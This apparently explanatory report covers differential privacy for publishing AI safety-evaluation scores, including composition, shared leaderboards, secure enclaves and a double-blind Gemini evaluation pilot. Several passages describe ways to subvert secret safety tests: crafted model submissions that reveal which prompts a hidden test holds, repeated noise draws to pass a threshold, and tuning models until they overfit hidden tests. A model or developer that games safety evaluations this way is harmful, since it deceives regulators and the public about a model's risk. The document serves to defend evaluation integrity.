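Clipping can make the more dangerous of two models look safer. Suppose a test counts the files that an agent deletes without permission. One model deletes two files in each of 1,000 tasks. Another deletes none in 998 tasks and 10,000 in each of the other two. The first model's mean is 2 files per task, and the second's is 20. If the developer clips the counts at 20, the first model's mean is still 2, but the second's falls to 0.04, which makes it look 50 times safer than the first. An interval around 0.04 would not help, because it would describe the clipped mean and not the true one. A better estimator would not help either, because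 of the trade-off between bias, error and privacy.

The developer can partly remedy this by also publishing the share of items above the limit. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₂ to the number of such items gives a privacy guarantee of ε₂, however extreme the scores are. If the total budget is ε = 1 and the developer sets ε₂ = 0.2, that leaves 0.8 for the mean, and the noise in the mean rises by 25%.

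This works only if extreme results are fairly common. At ε₂ = 0.2, the noisy count has to be above 11.5 before a reader can be 95% confident that even one task exceeded the limit. To have a 95% chance of a count that high, the test would need about 23 such tasks, or 2.3% of the total. The two disastrous runs would go unnoticed. Using ε₂ = 1 for the count would lower the threshold to 2.3 and the number of tasks needed to about 5, but the two runs would still usually go unnoticed.

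The share also does not show how far above the limit the scores were. A developer can publish separate counts for several bands, such as 20 to 200 files, 200 to 2,000 and more than 2,000. Because the bands do not overlap, adding noise of scale 2/ε₂ to each count is enough, however many bands there are. The developer must choose the bands before seeing the scores.

A promise to report every disaster separately, outside the privacy guarantee, leaks information even when no report appears, because readers then learn that no task in the test had such a result.

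### What national institutes ask evaluators to report

Official guidance increasingly recommends confidence intervals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes them for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. Privacy noise at ε = 1 would widen that interval by only about one percentage point in total.

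The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft guidance about automated benchmarks, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims carefully. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a separate publication on statistical models, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may quantify uncertainty inaccurately or conflate different notions of performance. If a report gives only the interval of 3.9% to 4.5% for the 4.2% example, readers may conflate these notions by assuming that the interval covers requests outside the test.

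Some of what the guidance asks for requires no access to the scores, while other items require further private queries:

| Information | Further private query? |
|---|---|
| Purpose, metric, model version, settings and conflicts of interest | No |
| How the developer wrote and validated the prompts, and in which languages | No, if it is the same whichever prompt one replaces |
| Interval for a pass/fail rate | No |
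| Interval for a clipped mean | Yes, unless the developer uses the wide bound on the spread |
| How often human reviewers disagreed with an automated grader | Yes |
| Whether one model is better than another on the same items | Yes, for the most precise comparison |
| How each change to the test procedure affected the results | Yes, for every change |

The last row comes from *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators who refine their prompts or grading rules to document each iteration and its effect. If they measure those effects on the secret items and publish them, ten iterations use as much of the budget as ten scores. They can avoid this by refining the procedure on separate practice items.

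Comparing two models can also justify a separate query. Suppose they comply with 42 and 56 of the same 1,000 prompts, including 36 that both comply with. Readers who see only the two rates have to treat the samples as independent, so the difference of 1.4 points is weak evidence, at 1.5 standard errors even without noise. But the models differ on only 26 prompts, and accounting for this makes the difference 2.8 standard errors. Publishing the difference directly at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, which reduces the difference to 2.4 standard errors. Readers also need a noisy count of the prompts on which the models differ, and that uses more of the privacy budget.

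ISED also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. A regulator could receive the exact scores, including the two disastrous runs, while the public sees noisy ones. The privacy guarantee then holds only against people who haven't seen the exact scores, so it depends on the regulator keeping them secret.

### How repeated releases add up

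Each new figure computed from the same items gives an attacker more information. If a developer publishes one figure at ε₁ and another at ε₂, the first is at most e^ε₁ times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour. Given the first figure, the second is at most e^ε₂ times as likely. The pair is therefore at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂) times as likely, so the total ε is ε₁ + ε₂, a result called basic composition. It holds even if the developer chooses the second statistic after seeing the first figure, and the δ values also add.

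By this rule, 100 releases at ε = 0.1 have a total of ε = 10. That assumes every figure points as strongly as possible towards the same conclusion about an item. In practice the noise makes some figures point towards a violation and others towards a refusal, so much of the evidence cancels out. Advanced composition uses this to prove that k releases, each at ε, have a total of at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

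as long as the developer accepts a small δ. The first term allows for an unlucky run of noise and grows only as √k. The second covers the average drift of the evidence towards the truth, which is small for each release when ε is small. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 with δ = 10⁻⁶, the terms are 5.26 and 1.05, for a total of about 6.3.

At ε = 0.1 per release and δ = 10⁻⁶, basic composition gives a lower total than the theorem for up to 34 releases. At ε = 1 per release, basic composition gives a lower total for any number of releases, because e − 1 is more than 1. Both bounds are valid, so the developer can use the smaller one.

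Zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Covington and colleagues use in their algorithm, is a simpler way to track the privacy loss from Gaussian noise. A release with sensitivity Δ and noise of standard deviation σ has a privacy loss of ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), and the losses from successive releases add up. The developer then converts the total ρ to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). The developer can also calculate the privacy loss exactly, because k Gaussian releases with the same σ give the same protection as one release with noise σ/√k.

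The table compares these methods for 100 releases. Every figure has noise with a standard deviation of 14.1Δ, the same as Laplace noise at ε = 0.1.

| Noise and accounting method | Total ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, basic composition | 10 | 0 |
| Laplace, advanced composition | 6.3 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Gaussian, adding up ρ | 4.0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Gaussian, exact | 3.3 | 10⁻⁶ |

The two Laplace rows differ only in the accounting, as do the two Gaussian rows. Within each pair, the published figures and the actual protection are the same. An auditor comparing two developers' stated ε therefore needs to know how each developer calculated it.

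### New model versions and shared leaderboards

Testing each new version of a model on the same 1,000 prompts has the same effect on privacy as publishing many metrics from a single run, because replacing one prompt could change the score of every version. If the total privacy budget is ε = 1 and there are four versions, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points on each rate, slightly less than the sampling error of 0.63. With twelve versions and the same budget, Gaussian noise is better, but its standard deviation is 1.5 points, more than twice the sampling error.

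Larger tests support more releases. With 10,000 prompts, the developer could publish 22 Gaussian releases before the noise exceeded the sampling error of 0.2 points.

The developer should set the number of releases in advance. A developer who doesn't know how many there will be could use half of the remaining privacy budget for each release and never exceed the total. But the tenth release would then have an ε of about 0.001, and its noise would be larger than the whole range from 0% to 100%.

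When several developers use the same test, the privacy budget must cover all their results. Secret shared tests are becoming more common. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that lets developers and researchers assess models on blind datasets, beginning with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Suppose ten developers each submit five models to a test of 1,000 prompts, and the organiser publishes all 50 violation rates with a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Each rate needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, so the leaderboard would distinguish only models whose rates are far apart.

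The organiser could show each developer only their own five results and give each a separate budget of ε = 1, which would reduce the noise to 0.94 points. But if the developers pooled their results, the total ε would be about 3.5, and the organiser can't easily prevent pooling. Dividing the prompts into ten groups of 100, one for each developer, would keep the total ε at 1 even with pooling, because each prompt would affect only one developer's results. But the noise would then be at least 7 points, and the developers would no longer be taking the same test.

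The organiser can instead announce a score only when a submission beats the current record by a set margin, adding noise to the margin and to each comparison, much as Durfee's search for a clipping limit does. Submissions that fall short use almost none of the budget, however many there are, and only new records use a substantial amount. The noise has to be about twice as large as in Durfee's search, because replacing a prompt can improve some models' scores and worsen others'.

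### Prompts and users that belong together

Composition adds up the information that many figures reveal about one item. A similar problem arises when one figure depends on many related items. For example, if each of the 20 paraphrases has a guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantee for all 20 together is only ε = 20.

With Gaussian noise, the general formula for groups can give a meaningless guarantee, because it multiplies δ by about e^20/1.7, which turns 10⁻⁶ into a number far above 1. Replacing all 20 paraphrases moves the mean by 20Δ. For a shift of that size, the exact calculation shows that noise of 4.22Δ gives an ε of about 33 with δ kept at 10⁻⁶, which is still no practical protection.

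A developer who treats each family as a single record should define the families while writing the prompts. Grouping finished prompts by similarity is riskier because a replacement prompt that resembles two groups could merge them and so change more than one record.

Users who contribute many conversations need the same treatment. Suppose a test uses 1,000 conversations from 200 users, with a limit of 100 per user. Replacing one user's conversations could move the mean by 0.1, so protecting users at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If the developer first averages each user's scores and then averages the 200 results, one user can move the mean by at most 1/200, and the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

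This changes the statistic by giving every user equal weight. If one person made 100 attempts to get weapon instructions and succeeded in 50, they would raise the published rate by 0.25 percentage points instead of 5. A developer who wants to measure misuse might prefer to publish the share of users who succeeded at least once, which has the same sensitivity of 1/200.

### Retiring test items

Once the budget for a set of items runs out, the developer has to stop publishing results from those items. Neither waiting nor testing a different model restores the budget.

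Replacing the prompts gradually avoids a sudden break. Suppose the developer publishes a result every three months at ε = 0.25 and replaces the oldest 250 of the 1,000 prompts each time. Each prompt then affects four releases, for a total ε of 1, so the series can continue indefinitely. The noise in each result has a standard deviation of 0.57 points. But the developer needs 250 new prompts every quarter, and some changes in the score will come from the prompts instead of the model.

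The order in which the developer replaces prompts must not depend on the scores. If the developer removed prompts that every model refused, for example, removing a prompt would reveal its results.

A developer may want to publish harmless prompts after retiring them, so that outsiders can check their quality. The published prompts lose their protection, but the guarantee for each remaining prompt is unaffected, because it holds even against an attacker who knows every other item. Retired prompts from the same families as active ones should stay secret.

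### Noise also limits overfitting

When developers repeatedly use a hidden test to choose between models, its scores become too favourable. Differential privacy limits this overfitting too.

Suppose a developer sees only private scores, with a total budget of ε, and adjusts the model in response. Replacing one test prompt with a fresh prompt of the same kind changes the probability of any given final model by a factor of at most e^ε. So, on average, the violation rate on fresh prompts is at most e^ε times the exact rate on the test prompts. If the average test rate is 4.2%, a total ε of 0.1 limits the average rate on fresh prompts to 4.6%. With ε = 1 the limit is 11.4%, which is too loose to be of much use.

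Later theorems give tighter error bounds for large tests with many releases. If someone asks k questions about a test set of n items, choosing each question using the earlier answers, the worst error from overfitting grows roughly as √(k/n) when the answers are exact. With suitable noise, the total error can grow as slowly as k^(1/4)/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these expressions are 0.32 and 0.06 for 10,000 items and 1,000 questions.

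In 2015, Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and four colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called the reusable holdout. It uses an open set of items, which the developer can study freely, and a secret set. For each new model, the procedure compares the scores on the two sets. If they agree to within a noisy tolerance, it reports the score on the open set, which reveals very little about the secret items. If they disagree, it reports the secret score with noise and deducts from the budget. The developer can therefore test a very large number of models, provided that few of them overfit the open set.

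Dwork and colleagues tested the procedure on 10,000 artificial records with random labels, which no classifier could predict with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst used feedback from the secret set to choose which of 10,000 attributes to include in a classifier. The reported accuracy on the secret set was more than 60% with exact feedback, but stayed close to 50% with the reusable holdout.

For a safety test, the open prompts have to be similar to the secret ones, and developers have to avoid training on the open prompts. A model that had learned to refuse the open prompts would score differently on the two sets nearly every time, and each disagreement would use up more of the budget.

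## Running the release and letting others check it

To check a claim of differential privacy, an outsider has to know which program ran, on which scores and how many times. A reader can't tell from a published violation rate of 4.2% whether anyone added noise to it. Even a figure of 4.31%, which no exact count out of 1,000 prompts could produce, proves only that someone changed the number.

### Who sees the raw scores

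In the central model, the usual arrangement, one trusted organisation holds the raw scores, adds the noise and publishes the result. In a safety test, others often see the records too. An evaluator who tests a proprietary model through the developer's ordinary interface sends the developer every prompt in plain text, and the contractors who grade the responses also read the prompts. Adding noise to the average doesn't protect the prompts from the developer or the contractors. An auditor can watch the release to confirm that the developer adds the noise, but then the auditor also sees the raw scores.

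The local model removes the need for a trusted organisation by adding noise to each score before anyone collects it. With pass/fail scores and ε = 1, it keeps each true score with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and flips it otherwise. The collector can correct the average for these flips, but with 1,000 prompts the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, 21 times that of Laplace noise in the central model. This makes the local model too inaccurate to be of much use for a test of that size. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines (writing as Ted), reports that Apple collects some usage data from its devices this way, with ε between 2 and 16 per user per day.

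### What a secure enclave proves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the company running the computer can't read it. Using one keeps the accuracy of the central model and reduces the trust that model requires. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* how outsiders can check what runs inside.

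The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a signing key, and publishes certificates that identify genuine keys. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a fingerprint of the next layer before running it. The chip then signs an attestation report containing these fingerprints and a random number supplied by the user, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The user sends data only if every fingerprint matches the expected one.

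A fingerprint is meaningful only if users know which code produces it. Ideally, anyone can compile the public source code and get a bit-for-bit identical program, so even one honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest layers of software are secret, and assume that it will not collude with the cloud company. They also have to read the code, or trust someone who has, because an enclave will run even a program that publishes the exact mean.

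### Google's system

The Google system that tunes its own clipping limits is also the best-documented one that combines enclaves with differential privacy. In the Recorder app, it works as follows:

1. The phone of a user who has agreed to share data encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript and the privacy settings they must use.
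2. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains both the policy and the software that manages the decryption keys. Google therefore can't secretly give one user a different policy.
3. The key-management software, which runs in an enclave, gives keys only to enclaves running the listed programs.
4. A small language model sorts each transcript into a topic. The software resets the model after every upload, so nothing carries over to the next.
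5. Another program limits each upload's contribution, adds up the topics and adds noise. Google's analysts see only the noisy totals.

The policy fixes ε, δ, the noise algorithm and the number of times an upload can count towards a published result. In Cheu and colleagues' example, each upload counts only once. The key-management software keeps the record of past uses in the same database as the keys, so if Google wiped the record by restarting the system, it would also lose access to the data. Results stay encrypted until the software has updated that record. An operator therefore can't look at several noisy results and release the most convenient one.

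The policy does not fix the language model's question or the clipping limits, because the guarantee holds whatever they are. This is convenient for analysts, but outsiders can verify only a result's privacy, not its accuracy. Google could add thousands of invented transcripts or ask a misleading question, and the chart would still satisfy the stated ε. Readers of a safety score would also want proof that the developer used the stated prompts and a sound grader. A policy for a safety test could include fingerprints of the prompts and the grader.

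Google's two accounts differ on the unit of protection. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the Recorder chart as having "user-level ε = 1". Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate record, which protects a user at ε = 1 only if that user uploads once. The team plans to regroup uploads by user and time period inside the enclaves.

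Cheu and colleagues also admit that information could leak through side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data, how long a program runs and its pattern of memory use. They can't prove that the system deletes data on time either, because the keys have expiry dates but the enclave gets the time from Google's own servers.

### The double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a different use of enclaves. Google DeepMind wanted outsiders to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without getting its weights, and the outsiders wanted to keep their prompts from Google. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had processed, from a reserve held by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts,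 designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Both evaluations ran on PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. One party starts the enclave, and both check its attestation report. Each then uploads its secret material through an encrypted channel and reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the test only when both have approved it. Either side may hide parts of its code that contain trade secrets. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

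OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. In the AVERI test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses.

The pilot fell short of its design in three ways. Gemini's software contains proprietary functions that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because these require private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google a good deal, even though it was hiding the prompts from Google.

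*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code. Two years later, Trask, Messing and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

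### Who receives the score

The 2026 paper describes how to hide prompts and weights but doesn't describe adding noise to the results. A result that goes only to the owner of the prompts doesn't need noise. AVERI already had the prompts, so anything new it learned from a score would be about Gemini rather than the test.

An enclave can still reveal what is in a secret test if the exact score goes to the model's owner or the public. Suppose a developer suspects that a particular prompt is in a secret test of 1,000 and submits a model that refuses everything except that prompt. The score will be 0.1% if the prompt is in the test and 0% if it isn't, so an enclave that reports the score correctly tells the developer which is true. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the reported score could change the developer's odds that the prompt is in the test by a factor of at most 2.72.

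The two techniques work well together because the enclave hides the prompts during the test, and the noise limits what the published score reveals about them afterwards. The code that both parties approve could send the exact score to the owner of the prompts and a noisy one to everyone else.

Such a combination needs some things the pilot did not have. The enclave would have to generate the random numbers itself, because anyone who can predict the noise can subtract it. It would also need a lasting record of how much of the privacy budget earlier releases had used. The pilot's enclave shuts down after each test, so a new one would start without that record. Finally, the grading would have to take place inside the enclave. If AVERI's staff grade the responses elsewhere and add the noise themselves, readers have to trust that AVERI did both correctly. Lagzdin and Ramage describe a language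 model that grades on-device features inside Google's enclaves. A safety test could do the same, if the evaluator is willing to rely on an automated grader.

### Faults that void the guarantee

A program can implement a method proven to be private and still leak information, because computers can't store every real number. Software commonly generates Laplace noise by taking the logarithm of a fraction chosen from a finite list, so it can produce only certain values.

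The gambler again knows all but one score and has to decide whether the true rate is 0.041 or 0.042. Suppose the software can only add or subtract 0.0003, 0.0011 or 0.0024 as noise. A published figure of 0.0431 requires noise of 0.0021 if the rate is 0.041, and 0.0011 if it is 0.042. Since 0.0021 is impossible, the rate must be 0.042, which means the last prompt was a violation. Real software has vastly more possible noise values, but the final digits of a published figure can rule out a candidate rate in the same way.

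Ilya Mironov described this attack in 2012 and found that all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then publicly available were vulnerable. Ordinary testing does not catch the fault. *Why Floating-Point Numbers are Leaking Your Data* describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm has a valid proof and passes all its tests, yet reveals the postcodes where its customers spend the most.

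Mironov's remedy rounds the noisy result to a coarse grid, with a proof that accounts for the computer's arithmetic. For counts, using whole numbers throughout is simpler. The discrete Laplace mechanism adds a whole number k to the count with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). This gives the same guarantee as ordinary Laplace noise, and every whole number is a possible result whichever dataset is the real one. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.36 violations, slightly less than the 1.41 of ordinary Laplace noise. The software has to draw k with exact arithmetic. For clipped costs, the developer can round each cost to a whole cent and scale the noise to the clipping limit in cents. There is also a discrete version of Gaussian noise.

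Other faults come from how people run the release. Suppose the exact violation rate is 4.2% and the developer needs a published figure of 3.8% or lower to meet the 5% threshold. At ε = 1, a single noise draw has a 0.9% chance of producing such a figure. A developer who secretly draws 100 times has a 60% chance of getting at least one. This is dishonest and also weakens privacy, since publishing the lowest of ten draws raises ε from 1 to 10.

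An attacker who can request the same statistic repeatedly has a similar advantage, because averaging 100 answers reduces the noise tenfold. LinkedIn prevents this in a service for advertisers by always giving the same answer to the same question on the same day. It derives the noise from a fixed seed, which has to stay secret.

Ted's list shows that even large organisations leave things out of their accounts:

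- Facebook used two further private calculations to prepare a dataset about shared links, and its paper does not say how much of the privacy budget they used.
- LinkedIn published monthly hiring reports that each covered three months. Every hiring event therefore appeared in three reports, and Ted triples the stated ε to 14.4.
- Facebook left regions with fewer than 300 users out of its mobility maps, apparently without adding noise to the counts that decided this. The presence or absence of a region can then depend on one person, much as a clipping limit taken from the exact scores can.
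- A project that shared data from smart meters used a random 12.4% of its records, which strengthens the guarantee, but calculated the benefit wrongly. Its paper multiplied an ε of 6.8 by 0.124 to get 0.84. The correct formula, ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)), gives 4.72.

Outsiders could find these faults because the organisations had published enough detail. An enclave with a public policy would prevent some of them, such as unrecorded reruns, but it would still run a wrong formula.

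### What to disclose

In NIST's final guidelines, published in March 2025, Near and Darais arrange the factors that determine real-world protection in a pyramid. As NIST explained when it released the draft, ε is at the top, factors that can undermine the guarantee, such as poor security, are in the middle, and how the organisation collects its data is at the bottom. Each level depends on those below it, so a small ε gives little protection if the raw scores are on an unprotected server.

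Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, drew on these guidelines and other sources to design a standard disclosure card. For the 4.2% example, a completed card might contain the following:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Statistic and intended use | Violation rate on 1,000 harmful prompts, for comparison with a 5% threshold |
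| Type of guarantee | Pure differential privacy |
| Unit of protection | One prompt and its score, with replacement |
| Privacy parameters | ε = 1, δ = 0 |
| Unprotected quantities | Number of prompts, topic, two sample prompts |
| Who saw the raw scores | The developer's evaluation team and one outside auditor |
| Other releases from the same prompts | None, past or planned |
| Accounting | One release, so no composition |
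| Steps before the noise | Limits of 0 and 1 set in advance; grader tuned on other prompts |
| Mechanism | Discrete Laplace noise added to the count |

Nanayakkara and colleagues let organisations choose among three levels of detail. The lowest requires only basic facts such as the name, purpose and year, and the middle adds ε and the unit of protection. Only the highest requires organisations to state which quantities are unprotected, how the accounting was done and who must be trusted. A safety score needs the highest level, because readers could not see most of the faults above at the other two.

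Researchers entered 21 differential privacy deployments in a prototype registry and tested it with 16 practitioners, who liked the idea but worried about the effort and risk of making their choices public. According to Harvard's engineering school, a public registry has since opened, with self-reported entries from organisations including Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office. Auditors can use an entry to see what to check, but it isn't evidence that anyone has checked it.

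### Simpler alternatives

A developer might prefer to round the score, set a minimum group size or share the result with only a few people. The table compares these options for the same test, in which the model complied with 42 of 1,000 prompts:

| Option | What the public sees | Typical error added | Limit on what the score reveals about one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest half point | 4.0% | 0.14 points | None |
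| Publish only groups of 50 or more | 4.2% | 0 | None |
| Share with selected recipients | Nothing, or a summary | 0 for the recipients | Depends on the recipients |
| Laplace noise, ε = 1 | For example, 4.3% | 0.14 points | Odds change by a factor of at most 2.72 |

Rounding to the nearest half percentage point loses about as much accuracy as adding the noise, but what it reveals depends on whether the total happens to fall next to a rounding boundary. If a gambler knows that 41 of the other 999 prompts were violations, the total is 41 or 42 out of 1,000. Both round to 4.0%, so the gambler learns nothing about the last prompt. If 42 of the others were violations, the total is 42 or 43. Since 43 rounds to 4.5%, a published 4.0% proves that the model refused the last prompt.

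An attacker who can submit models doesn't need luck to find out whether a suspected prompt is in the test; about twenty submissions would be enough. They can submit a model that complies with that prompt and a small, arbitrary selection of all other prompts, then adjust the selection until the published rate jumps from 0% to 0.5%. At that point the model complies with exactly three test prompts. If they then make the model refuse the suspected prompt too and the rate falls back to 0%, that prompt is in the test.

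Rounding does have two advantages. Readers know the largest possible error, and repeating a query reveals nothing new. Wikipedia's page-view statistics come in both rounded and differentially private versions. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) wrote documentation to explain the errors in both versions, because researchers know little about how people who use such data respond to it.

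A minimum group size doesn't protect the overall rate, since 1,000 prompts exceed any reasonable minimum. It hides small categories, but if the developer publishes the overall rate and every category except one, readers can calculate the missing one by subtraction. An attacker who can add records can also enlarge a small group until it reaches the minimum. Google plans to offer minimum group sizes in its system, and Cheu and colleagues consider them appropriate only for customers who trust the operator.

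Sharing results with selected recipients is the only option that allows exact scores and discussion of individual failures. It also lets someone control what everyone else learns. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators can freely publish tests they run on a released model, but that the results of pre-release tests are under a non-disclosure agreement or need its approval. OpenAI also has the final say over which excerpts appear in its own reports. A regulator who receives exact scores may be well informed, but the public has to trust both the regulator and the company.

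### Current practice

Writers on AI governance have long included differential privacy among the tools that could open AI companies to outside scrutiny. OpenMined groups it with enclaves and encrypted computation in a framework called structured transparency, which aims to let organisations answer agreed questions using data they don't share. The framework separates hiding a computation's inputs, which the 2026 pilot put into practice, from limiting what its output reveals, which is the purpose of adding noise.

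Governments have mostly considered differential privacy as a way to protect personal data. A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required NIST to produce guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, including its use in AI. In NIST's announcement of the draft guidelines, Naomi Lefkovitz, one of their editors, recommended the technique as a layer of defence against attacks that extract training data from models, but said it would not stop every attack. The announcement did not discuss using it to protect secret test prompts.

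No AI developer seems to have publicly released safety-evaluation scores with differential privacy. Ted's list, which is admittedly incomplete, includes censuses, keyboards, maps and job markets but no safety scores. Its closest entry is a safety classifier that Google trained on differentially private synthetic data, where the noise protects training examples.

AI companies publish other statistics with differential privacy. OpenAI adds noise to the figures on its Signals website, which show what people use ChatGPT for. It promises "message-level privacy", so the guarantee is weaker for someone who sent hundreds of the messages in the sample. Google's Recorder chart is similar, and Lagzdin and Ramage suggest using the same system to measure how accurate the app's summaries are. That would be an evaluation score with differential privacy, though of quality rather than safety.
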